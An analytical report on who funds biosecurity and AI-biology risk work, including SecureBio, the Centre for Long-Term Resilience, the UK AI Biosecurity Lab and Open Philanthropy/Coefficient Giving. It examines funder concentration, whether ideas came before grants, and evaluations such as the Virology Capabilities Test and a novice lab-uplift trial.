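Donors paid for most of SecureBio's growth, while developers pay for some of its assessments. Donor funding lets it write a test that no customer has ordered and later charge customers to use it. A consultancy could do the same, but it would have to risk its own money first.

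Another evaluator, Active Site, studied whether a model that can answer difficult virology questions is also useful to a beginner in a laboratory. Tests like SecureBio's do not settle this, and Mueller and Donoughe acknowledge that it is uncertain how scores on those tests translate into real danger.

Hong and colleagues (2026) reported Active Site's trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or both the internet and AI models. Both groups attempted practical tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic material. The main measure was how many people completed the core sequence of tasks.

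Only 5.2% of the group with AI models did, compared with 6.6% of the group without. With about 76 people in each group, that is four people against five, which is too few to suggest that AI made anyone worse or to rule out a modest benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, though that difference could also be due to chance.

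The trial, run in the summer of 2025, is evidence against the idea that models of that time could turn most beginners into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence about people who already have some training, who might know which questions to ask and notice when an answer is wrong. Newer models may also help beginners more. By April 2026, SecureBio was testing GPT-5.5, which did better on SecureBio's virology test than any earlier model, except possibly a few whose scores were within the margin of error.

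A developer that wants advice before releasing a model can't easily buy this kind of evidence. SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for eight days, long enough to run existing tests and question the model but far too short to recruit and supervise 153 beginners in a laboratory. Fees for evaluations before release will therefore tend to pay for quick tests on computers. Trials with people need a funder willing to wait months for results and to accept that developers may have replaced the models by then.

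## Who paid for the UK groups

Private donors have given or promised at least £7 million to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. The British government has promised £100 million to a new body, the AI Biosecurity Lab. In Britain, philanthropy has mostly paid for advice on testing, disease surveillance and laboratory work, much of which the state funds.

### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience

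| Funder | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Over $2.8 million | By June 2022 |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $100,000 | By June 2022 |
| A private foundation | Over £1 million | In the centre's 2022 annual report |
| The Powoki Foundation | $100,000 | In the centre's 2022 annual report |
| Open Philanthropy | £4 million over 3 years, plus up to £3 million in matching | Unclear, probably after 2022 |

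The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. The EA Infrastructure Fund supports projects linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with limited resources. Sentinel Bio also lists a grant to the centre.

Open Philanthropy gave the Centre for Long-Term Resilience general support, and counted the grant towards its work on both AI and biosecurity. Good Ventures' *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience* lists the same award, so the money came from Moskovitz and Tuna. The centre has separate policy teams for biosecurity, AI and risk management. If it divided the £4 million equally among the three teams, biosecurity would get about £444,000 a year.

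The centre has a reason to find other donors, because Open Philanthropy will match each pound they give. But even if the centre raised the full £3 million from them, Open Philanthropy would still pay £7 million of the combined £10 million.

The centre's legal name is Alpenglow Group Limited. According to Endole's *Alpenglow Group Limited*, a summary of its company filings, it had £3.84 million in the bank at the end of November 2024, up by £1.08 million in a year, and its staff had grown from eight to 15. Its liabilities of £3.93 million left net assets of just £272. This is probably not a sign of financial trouble, because nonprofits often record unspent grants as liabilities. Most of the cash was probably donors' money for future work.

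The centre doesn't report its income, so each funder's share can't be calculated. Open Philanthropy's £1.33 million a year comes to about £89,000 for each of the 15 employees, which might cover most of the payroll.

### The 2023 strategy and the screening guidance

The UK government published its Biological Security Strategy on 12 June 2023, with the aim of making the country resilient to biological threats by 2030. CLTR's first response, *Publication of the refreshed Biological Security Strategy*, welcomed the plan but did not claim any part in it.

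A longer response came out later that week. Rose, Nelson and colleagues (2023), in *Response to the UK Government's refreshed Biological Security Strategy (BSS)*, wrote for the centre together with researchers at Cambridge and Piers Millett of IBBIS. They had contributed through the Cabinet Office's open call for evidence, and then in roundtable discussions with its biological security team. They listed several commitments that "reflect our organisations' respective recommendations", including:

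- A lead minister and a senior official responsible for delivery, with an external advisory board to audit the work. The centre's *Future Proof* report had recommended external audit of this kind in 2021.
- A national surveillance network that would eventually use metagenomic sequencing to find unknown pathogens.
- A Biosecurity Leadership Council, through which the government could consult experts in universities and industry. The authors trace this proposal to evidence submitted to an inquiry in 2019.
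- Regular exercises to test the country's plans, with someone responsible for fixing the weaknesses they find.

"Reflect" here means only that the recommendations and the commitments match. The dates help the centre's case, since nobody could have written a 2021 recommendation to fit a 2023 strategy. But the authors chose which matches to list, and groups that make many recommendations will probably find some of them in a strategy with 15 priority outcomes. External audit is also standard practice in risk management, as the authors point out, so officials could easily have got the idea elsewhere.

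The government has since carried out some of what the groups had praised. In its latest implementation report, the UK government (2026) describes new metagenomic surveillance of patients and wastewater, and a working Biothreats Radar, which provides real-time data on biological incidents. This confirms that the commitments were real, but it doesn't show whose idea they were.

A request that the strategy didn't already contain is a better test of the groups' influence. Rose and colleagues suggested that the government formally commit to pursuing regulation of DNA screening, covering both DNA companies and the makers of benchtop devices, which let a laboratory make its own DNA. The government published screening guidance in October 2024, but King's College London describes it as voluntary. The UK government (2025) lists "new guidance and capabilities" against the misuse of emerging technologies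 among its achievements, and this probably includes the screening guidance.

So the groups got action on the subject they had raised, but not the legal force they had asked for. Modest influence on their part would explain this, but so would British officials mainly following the United States, which had published its own screening framework six months earlier.

If the centre did influence the 2023 strategy, Open Philanthropy's money probably didn't make this possible. Outside experts were already submitting evidence in March 2022, and Open Philanthropy isn't among the centre's known funders from that time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the private foundation have better claims to credit. Open Philanthropy's grant more likely helped pay for the centre's later growth.

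The centre has had access to people in government and Parliament. A UK Parliament transcript records Sophie Rose, its senior biosecurity policy adviser, giving evidence to a committee. She said her work had narrowed over the previous year to the deliberate misuse of biology. This is evidence that politicians wanted the centre's views, but not that they acted on them, because committees hear from many witnesses whose advice has no effect.

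### RAND Europe, Cambridge and Oxford

RAND Europe, the European arm of the American think tank, worked with the centre on a Global Risk Index of AI tools for biology, such as models that design proteins or predict how a virus will mutate. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* summarises the results. The two groups assessed 57 advanced tools and rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern. Several of these could help with tasks such as predicting mutations that let a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Another 15 were rated "Amber", meaning each needs a closer look.

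RAND is now building a successor that will assess new tools as they appear. It will publish summaries and share the detailed assessments with trusted government users. RAND is also planning a calculator that developers can use to estimate the risk of their own tools and find voluntary safeguards.

RAND doesn't name a funder for either project in this account. The centre could have paid for its share of the index from general support, in which case no grant would mention the index. RAND has received large grants from Open Philanthropy in the United States, but this doesn't mean those grants paid for work in Europe.

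Tallinn co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 and gave it early funding, so his money has supported two of the groups behind the joint response to the 2023 strategy. Hobson, Sundaram and Smith (2022) had already sent the Cabinet Office a submission on behalf of the Cambridge centre and a biosecurity initiative at St Catharine's College. Hobson and Sundaram then helped to write the joint response, as did Millett, who became a director of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's company in November 2024. Because the groups overlap so much, it is hard to attribute a recommendation to one of them, and harder to attribute it to that group's donors.

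Open Philanthropy agreed in 2018 to give Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute up to about £13.4 million, much of it conditional on hiring. The institute closed in April 2024, but lack of money doesn't seem to have been the reason. By the institute's account, starting in 2020 the university's philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring or raising funds, and later decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

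Some of its biosecurity expertise survived elsewhere, since Millett of IBBIS and Snyder-Beattie of Open Philanthropy had both worked there.

### The AI Biosecurity Lab

The government announced its AI Biosecurity Lab on 24 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes an independent nonprofit that will use advanced AI models to help the country prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. It will begin with earlier detection of outbreaks and faster development of vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office puts the total backing at up to £300 million:

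| Source | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|
| UK government | £100 million | Government funding |
| OpenAI | £100 million | Computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million | Model credits, model access and technical support |

Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models for biology, will also collaborate with the lab, but the Cabinet Office does not state the value of their contributions.

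Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the companies are contributing credits rather than cash. A credit lets the lab use a company's service up to a certain value, at prices the company sets. The lab can't use credits to hire a virologist, rent a laboratory or buy a rival's product. Only a third of the £100m can pay for such things, and all of that comes from the government.

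The credits may also be worth less to the lab than their face value. If the lab would otherwise have spent £30 million of its own money on AI models, £200 million in credits would free that money for other purposes. The remaining £170 million in credits would cover extra use that the lab wouldn't have bought at full price. This could still be useful, but the lab would presumably prefer the cash. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value too, especially if they have spare computing capacity.

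Access to the models may be worth more than any price the companies put on it. Developers often stop their public models from answering sensitive biological questions that a lab working on dangerous pathogens may need to ask. If the companies give the lab versions with fewer restrictions, they will provide something that neither the government nor a philanthropist could buy elsewhere. Anthropic's technical support is closer to cash than credits are, since it gives the lab skilled people's time.

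Stan noted that the government hadn't named a director, a site or a start date, or said how long the £100 million would have to last. If it lasted four years, it would come to £25 million a year, about 19 times the yearly value of Open Philanthropy's grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

### The British state as a payer

The government said in 2023 that it was spending £1.5 billion a year to support its biosecurity strategy, more than a thousand times what Open Philanthropy's grant gives the centre each year. Rose and colleagues couldn't tell whether any of that money was new. The latest implementation report also includes a pandemic preparedness strategy backed by about £1 billion. King's College London reports more than £1 billion for a network of biosecurity centres, including work on the government's animal health site at Weybridge.

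These sums may overlap, and much of the money would be needed even if AI didn't exist. For AI, a closer comparison is the AI Security Institute, which Stan reports will get £120 million from the same package as the new lab. Not all of this will go to biology, but King's College London says the results of Britain's strategy include a standing capacity to test whether frontier AI could assist chemical or biological misuse. In the United States, SecureBio built similar expertise largely on donations.

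This makes it harder to credit philanthropic funders with the work done in Britain. The American government also pays for biosecurity, but Britain has put large sums into public or publicly backed bodies that work specifically on AI, and philanthropists aren't the obvious originators of work that the state commissions and funds.

A defender of the funders can reply that philanthropically funded groups helped to make the case for this spending. Advice costs little compared with the spending it might influence. If the centre's work improved the use of 0.1% of the £1.5 billion, it would affect £1.5 million a year, more than Open Philanthropy's annual grant. An effect this small would be almost impossible to detect in government accounts, so the lack of visible proof is only weak evidence against the reply.

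There is still little positive evidence, mainly the submissions, the roundtables and the resemblance between some earlier recommendations and the 2023 strategy. COVID-19 is a more obvious reason for the government to spend more, since Rose and colleagues cite an estimate that the pandemic cost the government £376 billion. The 2023 strategy also updated one from 2018, and the centre's company dates only from November 2019, so officials had a biosecurity strategy before the centre existed.

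The evidence is weaker still for the AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab builds on the 2023 strategy, so any influence the groups had on that document may have carried over. But the Cabinet Office doesn't mention a think tank or philanthropic funder in its account of how the lab came about. Press releases rarely thank outside advisers, so this omission proves little. A statement from an official involved in the decision would be much better evidence either way. The government hopes philanthropists will help fund the lab in future, but they would be joining a project the state has already started.

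## How few funders there are and how far they are independent

In early 2024 Open Philanthropy probably supplied between 55% and 70% of the philanthropic money aimed specifically at catastrophic biological risk. The next largest funder gave about a third as much. The case for crediting funders depends on this concentration, because one grantmaker's judgement comes close to deciding what the field produces only when nonprofits can't take a rejected plan elsewhere.

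### The size of the field

*How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy*, a survey from early 2024, gives the most detailed estimate, based on about 40 hours spent finding foundations and estimating their spending. It puts all biosecurity philanthropy at roughly $1 billion a year. In its count of individual foundations, about four-fifths of the money came from the Wellcome Trust, the Gates Foundation, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and CEPI, an international coalition that pays for vaccine development. These funders mainly support disease surveillance, research on how pathogens cause disease, and vaccines. On this broad definition of biosecurity, Open Philanthropy gave about 3% of the total.

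Its share looks very different among the funders that concentrate on catastrophic risks:

| Funder | Estimated biosecurity spending per year |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $30 million |
| Effective Giving, which advises wealthy donors | $10 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1.7 million |
| Founders Pledge | $1 million |

All four have links to effective altruism, and together they gave $42.7 million. The survey gives a low-confidence estimate that funders of this kind supplied more than 80% of philanthropic money for catastrophic biological risk. If they supplied exactly 80%, the total was about $53 million and Open Philanthropy gave 56% of it. If they supplied all of it, Open Philanthropy gave 70%.

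The figure for Founders Pledge looks too low. Its advisers directed $3 million to IBBIS in October 2023, and tax filings show another $548,000 for SecureBio that year. But correcting the figure would lower Open Philanthropy's share by only three or four percentage points.

A bigger problem is that the 80% follows partly from the definitions. The author counted everything the effective altruist funders spent on biosecurity as money for catastrophic risks. But the author mostly counted the big foundations' work on surveillance and vaccines as something else, even though a vaccine technology that CEPI paid for could matter a great deal in a catastrophe.

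The estimate is more convincing for two narrower subjects, AI and biology, and DNA screening. The author struggled to find philanthropic work explicitly on AI and biology that effective altruists weren't funding, and guessed that such work received between $1 million and $10 million a year, possibly less. The guess for DNA screening was similar. Under AI and biology, the survey lists one funder outside effective altruism, the Musk Foundation, at about $1.3 million a year, which would be a noticeable share in such a small area.

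The field has grown since then. Founders Pledge now estimates philanthropic funding for catastrophic biosecurity at "tens to low hundreds of millions annually". Coefficient Giving reports that it has made more than 140 biosecurity grants worth over $260 million. In its *Request for Proposals* (2026), its biosecurity team expected to direct more than $100 million in 2026. If the field receives $200 million this year, Coefficient Giving will supply about half.

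Coefficient Giving's figures are hard to reconcile. A reader commented on the 2024 survey that Open Philanthropy's grants database showed $191 million for biosecurity that February. The published total has since risen by only about $70 million, or roughly $30 million a year. Either spending has jumped in 2026, or Coefficient Giving hasn't added many of its recent grants to the total. In the second case, anyone who calculates its share from published grants will underestimate it. The $100 million also has to cover protective equipment, clean air, advocacy and training, so only part of it can fund work on AI.

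### Whose money the intermediaries spend

A list of funders can make a field's funding look more diverse than it is, because several intermediaries could be passing on money from the same donor. There is no sign that the main intermediaries here do this, but some don't name their donors.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is the clearest example of a separate funding source because it mainly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money. Tallinn made his fortune independently of Moskovitz and Tuna and was funding work on these risks before Open Philanthropy existed in its present form.

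Sentinel Bio pools money from unnamed philanthropists in Asia, Europe and North America, and claims that they have no influence over its research or grantmaking. That may be true of the pooled money, but for the Johns Hopkins grant Sentinel Bio only advised an outside donor, whose name isn't public either and who could have refused the advice. Some of Sentinel Bio's backers could also be giving through Coefficient Giving, which now accepts money from outside donors, and nobody outside the two organisations could tell.

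Founders Pledge's catastrophic-risk fund accepts money from anyone and doesn't publish a list of donors. Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* shows that the fund took in $8.25 million that year, three-quarters of everything it had ever received. Most of this probably came from a few large gifts, since Founders Pledge mentions strong funding late in the year. The fund granted only $1.68 million in 2025, including $200,000 for talks between American and Chinese experts on AI and biology and $150,000 to help the US government make better technical decisions on the same subject.

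Founders Pledge's members give much more money directly to charities. In 2023 they gave $30.3 million to charities working on global risks of all kinds, including $9.2 million to ones that Founders Pledge recommended. The donors behind IBBIS's founding grant, whom Founders Pledge advised, also remain unnamed.

Longview Philanthropy, another adviser to donors, has made a grant to SecureBio, according to Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. It is unclear whose money this was. Longview also works with Founders Pledge on nuclear risk, and the two helped set up a joint fund for it in 2025.

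Tax filings don't always show who gave the money, because donors can give through a charity that holds accounts for many people, and the filings then name only the charity. For example, Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit that works on protective equipment and air disinfection, received $1.6 million in grants in 2024, according to Grantable's *Blueprint Biosecurity*. The Good Ventures Foundation gave only $50,000 of this, while $915,000 came from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, one of the bodies that makes payments on Coefficient Giving's recommendation. If Coefficient Giving recommended that grant too, it was behind about 60% of the total, compared with the 3% that appears under Good Ventures' name. Another $250,000 came through Vanguard Charitable, which also holds accounts for donors.

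### Shared advisers

Funders with separate money can still rely on the same people's judgement. The clearest overlap is between Founders Pledge and Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy's *Founders Pledge — General Support (2018)* records a grant of $5.2 million to Founders Pledge, and its *Founders Pledge — General Support (2020)* records another of $1.5 million. These grants helped pay for the organisation, which advises donors, before it launched its catastrophic-risk fund in 2022. Its members' money is their own, but Open Philanthropy helped build an organisation that now counts as a separate funder.

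Christian Ruhl had roles at both Founders Pledge and Open Philanthropy for at least six months. He had managed the Founders Pledge fund since it began, and he stayed on as co-lead into 2026 after joining Open Philanthropy's biosecurity team in June 2025. In *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, a guide for philanthropists that Founders Pledge published in 2023, he argued that governments and traditional donors spend billions on health security but neglect the worst threats.

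Founders Pledge calls its independence "a strategic asset" and says it fills gaps where the largest funders are too slow, too politically constrained or too closely associated with particular actors. It also says it works particularly with Coefficient Giving on biosecurity. Sharing a colleague makes it easier for the two funders to avoid paying for the same thing twice, but it also makes it less likely that one will judge afresh a nonprofit the other has turned down.

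The same people recur as reviewers of research on the field. The guide's two outside reviewers were Joshua Monrad of Effective Giving and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of Open Philanthropy, who now runs Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team. Both also gave feedback on the 2024 survey, which its author wrote under contract to Open Philanthropy. They were obvious choices because few others knew the subject as well. But the two documents are less independent of each other than a new donor using both to decide where to give might assume.

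Less is known about who advises Sentinel Bio's donors, though the fund had ties to NTI before it opened. NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact to Integrate Biosecurity into Life Science Research Funding* (2024) lists Sentinel Bio, which was then "launching soon", as a founding signatory of an agreement to consider biosecurity when funding biological research. This link is weaker than shared staff because NTI receives money from funders and doesn't decide how they spend it.

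### A concentration index for SecureBio

Economists often measure how far a few companies dominate a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which works equally well for donors. It is the sum of the squares of each funder's share:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is 1 with a single funder and 0.1 with ten equal funders. Because it squares each funder's share, large funders count for more and a few tiny donations barely change the result. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal funders that would produce the same concentration.

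SecureBio is a good organisation to try this index on, because tax filings show six grants to it in 2023. Good Ventures gave $1.42 million, or 41% of the total, on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. The Aphorism Foundation gave 33%, Founders Pledge 16%, and three smaller funders about 10% between them. The squares of the three largest shares are 0.17, 0.11 and 0.02, and the smaller funders add less than 0.01. These add up to an index of about 0.30, equivalent to 3.3 equal funders.

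These grants come to about $3.5 million, but SecureBio reported around $4.2 million in donations that year. The remaining $0.7 million could have come from many small donors, which would lower the index, or from Good Ventures, which would raise it. This assumes that SecureBio and its funders recorded the grants in the same year, which charities and foundations don't always do. The table gives a range for the index that covers both possibilities, and shows how it changes when linked funders count as one.

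| How the funders are counted | Published grants only | Range with the missing $0.7 million |
|---|---|---|
| Each one separately | 0.30 | 0.21 to 0.36 |
| Good Ventures and Founders Pledge as one | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.49 |
| Good Ventures, Founders Pledge and the three smaller funders as one | 0.56 | 0.38 to 0.60 |

The third row treats all funders with known links to effective altruism as one funder, which leaves the Aphorism Foundation as the only other. By this count, SecureBio had the equivalent of fewer than two funders.

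Merging the funders goes too far for most purposes. If Moskovitz and Tuna had stopped giving in 2023, the other donors would still have had their own money, so someone worried about SecureBio's survival should count the funders separately. Merging them makes more sense for someone who wants to know how many different views of the field lay behind the grants. Even then, the evidence for merging Good Ventures with Founders Pledge is stronger for 2025, when they shared a member of staff, than for 2023.

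The same calculation for the whole field in early 2024 gives between 0.35 and 0.55, depending on how much money came from outside the four funders in the survey. SecureBio's funding was therefore probably less concentrated than the field's. Open Philanthropy was a major funder of SecureBio in 2023, but it paid less than half of the known total, and at least two other funders gave large sums. For that year, this weakens the claim that choosing a recipient amounts to originating its work.

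It is less of a problem for 2024. If SecureBio's $6.8 million in donations that year included all of Open Philanthropy's $4 million grant, that grant alone puts the index at 0.35 or more.

### The OpenAI Foundation

Relying on a dominant funder is risky partly because the funder may change its mind. In its 2026 call for proposals, Coefficient Giving listed early warning through metagenomic sequencing, the work that SecureBio's Detection division does, among the categories it was "much less likely to fund". Open Philanthropy had given that division $3.43 million the year before. Coefficient Giving could still renew its support outside the call, but a nonprofit starting similar work in May 2026 would have had reason to worry about funding.

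Three months later the OpenAI Foundation gave the division $17.2 million. So a second large funder has already made a difference by backing an approach that the first had made a lower priority.

The OpenAI Foundation's total commitments are very large, but only a small part is for biology. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) repeats a promise to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences and curing diseases, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and other programmes yet to be announced. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba reported that the resilience programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants. The programme's four priorities are preventing engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people.

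The foundation hasn't published a split of the $130 million, but if a quarter went to biology, that would be about $32 million, slightly more than Open Philanthropy was giving the whole field each year in early 2024. The one-quarter share is a guess, and more grants are due to follow, but $32 million is a more realistic figure for biosecurity than $1 billion. The foundation also plans to spend $25 billion on resilience and life sciences in later years, so it could eventually overtake Coefficient Giving.

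A second large funder doesn't necessarily make funding much less concentrated. A field with only two equal funders would have a concentration index of 0.5, which is within the range for this field in early 2024. For a single recipient, the index can even rise. If SecureBio's other donations stay at their 2024 level, the OpenAI Foundation will supply 72% of the total during the year of its grant, and the index will be at least 0.51. SecureBio will then be more dependent on its largest funder than it was before the grant. But its AI division can't use the grant, so this dependence is limited to Detection.

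### Money from AI developers

Anthropic's staff are another new source of donations. Some already give to SecureBio, though it is unclear how much. In one respect this is better for the field than another foundation, because each employee can decide separately and they may disagree about what to support. But many hold shares in the same company, so how much they can give will rise and fall together.

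The same is true of the OpenAI Foundation, because of its stake in OpenAI. Biosecurity has had trouble before with donors whose wealth depended on one company. NTI ran short of cash in 2002 after Ted Turner's AOL Time Warner shares lost most of their value. Two decades later, the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the withdrawal of other funders cost the field millions of dollars, according to *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*. A fall in the value of AI companies could hit the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's staff at the same time. Such a fall might also mean that AI was advancing more slowly than feared, making the work a little less urgent, but the models already in use would remain.

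The older donors also have some ties to the AI developers. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part in it. Their connection to Anthropic is looser than the OpenAI Foundation's to OpenAI, because neither of them runs the company and both had other wealth to give from. But the funders don't divide neatly into independent philanthropists and people with a stake in AI.

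Whether money from AI developers diversifies the funding base depends on what it funds. It mostly does for outbreak detection, protective equipment and clean air. A sequencing laboratory doesn't evaluate OpenAI's models, and the OpenAI Foundation has no obvious reason to influence its findings, so the main risk is that the funding stops.

For capability evaluations, the same money would largely replace one dependence with another. An evaluator that replaced a grant from Coefficient Giving with one from the OpenAI Foundation would be funded by a part-owner of a company whose models the evaluator tests. Money from Anthropic's staff raises the same difficulty for tests of Claude. Funding from several developers helps somewhat, since they compete with one another and an evaluator could keep operating if one withdrew. But they share an interest in evaluators not finding their models too dangerous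 to release.

### The Hewlett Foundation and public money

The Hewlett Foundation is a better example of a new and separate source of money for this kind of work. Its money comes from the fortune of William Hewlett, co-founder of the computer company Hewlett-Packard, not from effective altruist funders or AI developers. On 12 September 2026 it gave $3.4 million to Stephen Turner and colleagues at the University of Virginia, according to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*. That is about 60 times what Open Philanthropy set aside specifically for SecureBio's AI tests.

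The project will examine how well a model's benchmark scores predict what a person can do with its help. The researchers plan to recruit roughly 150 advanced undergraduates and first-year graduate students in biology and related subjects, and randomly assign them to write or correct laboratory protocols with either a leading AI model or a web search. Signature Science, a company working with the university, will score each protocol and then try to carry it out in a laboratory, without knowing which group wrote it. All the experiments will use harmless organisms and standard cell lines. Other members of the team will test whether they can remove dangerous knowledge from a model without making it less useful.

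This complements Active Site's trial, which tested beginners, because the Virginia students will already have some training. It is hard to tell from one grant whether Hewlett will become a regular funder of the field.

Governments spend much more on biosecurity than philanthropists do. *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy* put government spending at up to $100 billion a year, perhaps overstated by a factor of two, and said that governments probably supply most of the money for catastrophic risks too. This seems to contradict the former senior American policymaker, quoted by Founders Pledge, who said that "without philanthropists funding work in this area, it's not going to get funded". Both could be right if governments pay for the work they choose and rarely fund nonprofits' own ideas. The Johns Hopkins centre's large CDC award fits that pattern, since it is for a specific project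 on epidemic modelling.

Government contracts make evaluators less dependent on both philanthropists and AI developers, but they don't replace general support. SecureBio's work for the European Commission and the US government gives it customers who want to know if a model is dangerous and don't profit from its release. Public projects can also have ties to developers. For example, Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab will rely on OpenAI and Anthropic for up to two-thirds of its backing.

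## Whether the idea or the grant came first

If a nonprofit published an idea before it asked anyone for money, the funder probably didn't think of it. Comparing dates is therefore an obvious way to test the case for crediting funders, and the results are mixed in the three cases below. NTI proposed a shared DNA-screening tool almost four years before the grant that launched IBBIS. SecureBio had built its virology test before Open Philanthropy made a grant specifically for work on it. But Open Philanthropy was already paying the Johns Hopkins centre to study catastrophic biological risks when the centre defined the term.

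| | Free screening tool | Virology Capabilities Test | "Global catastrophic biological risk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public statement | January 2020 | April 2025 | 2017 |
| First relevant grant | October 2017 for NTI's biosecurity work; October 2023 for IBBIS | General donations by 2023; AI Safety Fund, date unclear | January 2017 |
| First working version | Between February and May 2024 | By March 2025 | 2017 |
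| First adoption | Date unclear; in use in China, the US and the EU by 2026 | 2025, by AI developers | By November 2018, in a grant title |

### The screening tool

NTI and the World Economic Forum announced the idea on 7 January 2020 in the Forum's *New Report Proposes Global DNA Synthesis Screening System to Counter Biotech Terror* (2020). Their working group had met in 2019. Later histories give the date as 2020, which is when the group's report came out.

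The group saw the problem largely as one of cost. In the World Economic Forum's *Biosecurity Innovation and Risk Reduction* (2020), it said that staff at DNA companies spent time examining suspicious orders and following up with customers. As the price of DNA fell, screening took a growing share of what companies earned, and a company could save money by stopping. The group proposed giving every company low-cost access to an agreed set of dangerous sequences and software to check orders against it. It wanted a technical consortium with at least two years of funding to build the tool by 2021, and an international body to oversee it.

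There is little sign that a funder wrote this plan. The group's 27 members included executives of DNA companies, academic biologists and Piers Millett, who later headed IBBIS, but nobody from Open Philanthropy. Yassif, who had moved from Open Philanthropy to NTI, isn't listed as a member or contributor. Funders did take part in NTI's wider initiative on biological risk, so they may have influenced the plan less formally.

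The idea wasn't entirely NTI's either. The US advisory board that took up DNA screening in 2006 had already recommended screening infrastructure for DNA providers and users, according to *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, a report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. NTI and its partners added a detailed plan for a common tool and an organisation to look after it.

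NTI's *International Biosafety and Biosecurity Initiative for Science* traces IBBIS to the same initiative as the 2020 report. The later steps were:

- Around 2022, four writers with ties to NTI, including Yassif, proposed IBBIS by name in *Science and Diplomacy*, as NTI reports.
- Probably late in 2022, NTI appointed Millett as founding director. Its announcement mentions a G7 meeting in Berlin that week, and Germany chaired the G7 that year. Millett worked as a consultant to NTI until IBBIS legally existed.
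- In 2023 NTI took the plan to Founders Pledge, whose advisers directed $3 million to it that October.
- On 15 February 2024, NTI (2024) launched IBBIS and described the screening tool as "now available". Paris Peace Forum's *Safeguarding Gene Synthesis* dates the launch of the free, open-source software to May. Companies may have had access to an earlier version in between.
- By 2026, DNA companies in China, the US and the EU had adopted the tool, according to IBBIS, which doesn't give a date for the first.

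The best evidence on who thought of IBBIS comes from the funder, Founders Pledge. In a list of its ten biggest bets, it says that NTI approached it "with the idea of developing a new independent organization". This is convincing because Founders Pledge had an incentive to claim the idea for itself. NTI had also already chosen the name and the director. Founders Pledge turned this fairly complete plan into an organisation, and its *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* adds that its catastrophic-risk fund made targeted grants towards the launch.

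Open Philanthropy's role is harder to judge because its first grant to NTI's biosecurity programme came about two years before the working group. Part of that grant was for international norms on research that could be misused, a category that could include DNA screening. But Open Philanthropy didn't mention DNA synthesis when it described the grant, or when it gave NTI another $8 million in February 2020, a month after the report came out.

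Open Philanthropy first named gene synthesis as a purpose of its 2023 grant, when the tool was nearly ready. If it had asked for this work in 2017, it would probably have mentioned it sooner. It more likely paid for some of the people and meetings that produced the idea. However, its grant descriptions are short, and staff may have discussed screening with NTI without writing it down.

The 2020 report also weakens one argument for crediting governments. The working group suggested that research funders require their grantees to buy DNA from suppliers that screen orders. NTI and its partners published this idea more than three years before President Biden's 2023 order set up a rule of this kind.

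### The Virology Capabilities Test

Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025. It measures whether a model can work out what has gone wrong in a virology experiment, which a beginner would usually ask an experienced colleague. Dozens of virologists contributed to its 322 questions, which combine text and images. Much of the knowledge tested is practical and rarely covered in textbooks, so people tend to learn it in the laboratory. A correct answer must include every true statement and no false ones.

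Virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on average on questions in their own areas of expertise. OpenAI's o3, the best model in the study, scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered.

The strict marking helps explain why even specialists scored so low. The virologists also worked alone, whereas in a real laboratory they could ask a colleague. A group of experts would probably score higher, which would reduce the model's lead.

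Open Philanthropy gave SecureBio a $37,000 grant. Good Ventures' *SecureBio* describes the grant as paying for work on SecureBio's "new VCT Benchmark", so SecureBio already had the benchmark by then.

Open Philanthropy made the grant in March 2025, a month before the paper came out, so the dates alone could suggest that the money came first. The grant description shows that the idea came before the grant, but many grant descriptions are too vague to show the order.

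SecureBio was already paying for its AI work from its general funds before the test. The AI Safety Fund also helped pay for the test. SecureBio seems to have chosen what to test and how, but it wasn't the first to think of questioning models about dangerous biology. Anthropic had hired Gryphon to do this by 2023.

AI developers adopted the test quickly. It also came up throughout a House committee hearing on AI and biology, according to Mueller and Donoughe, who call it their team's "flagship effort" of 2025. SecureBio built several other tests around the same time, including ABLE, which checks whether an AI agent can use specialised protein-design models for tasks such as redesigning viral proteins. The agents could use these tools effectively but applied their knowledge inconsistently across a design task with many steps.

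It is harder to say whether the idea or the grant came first for these other tests. SecureBio may have planned some of them before its multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving, and others may exist because the grant let it hire more people.

### Global catastrophic biological risk

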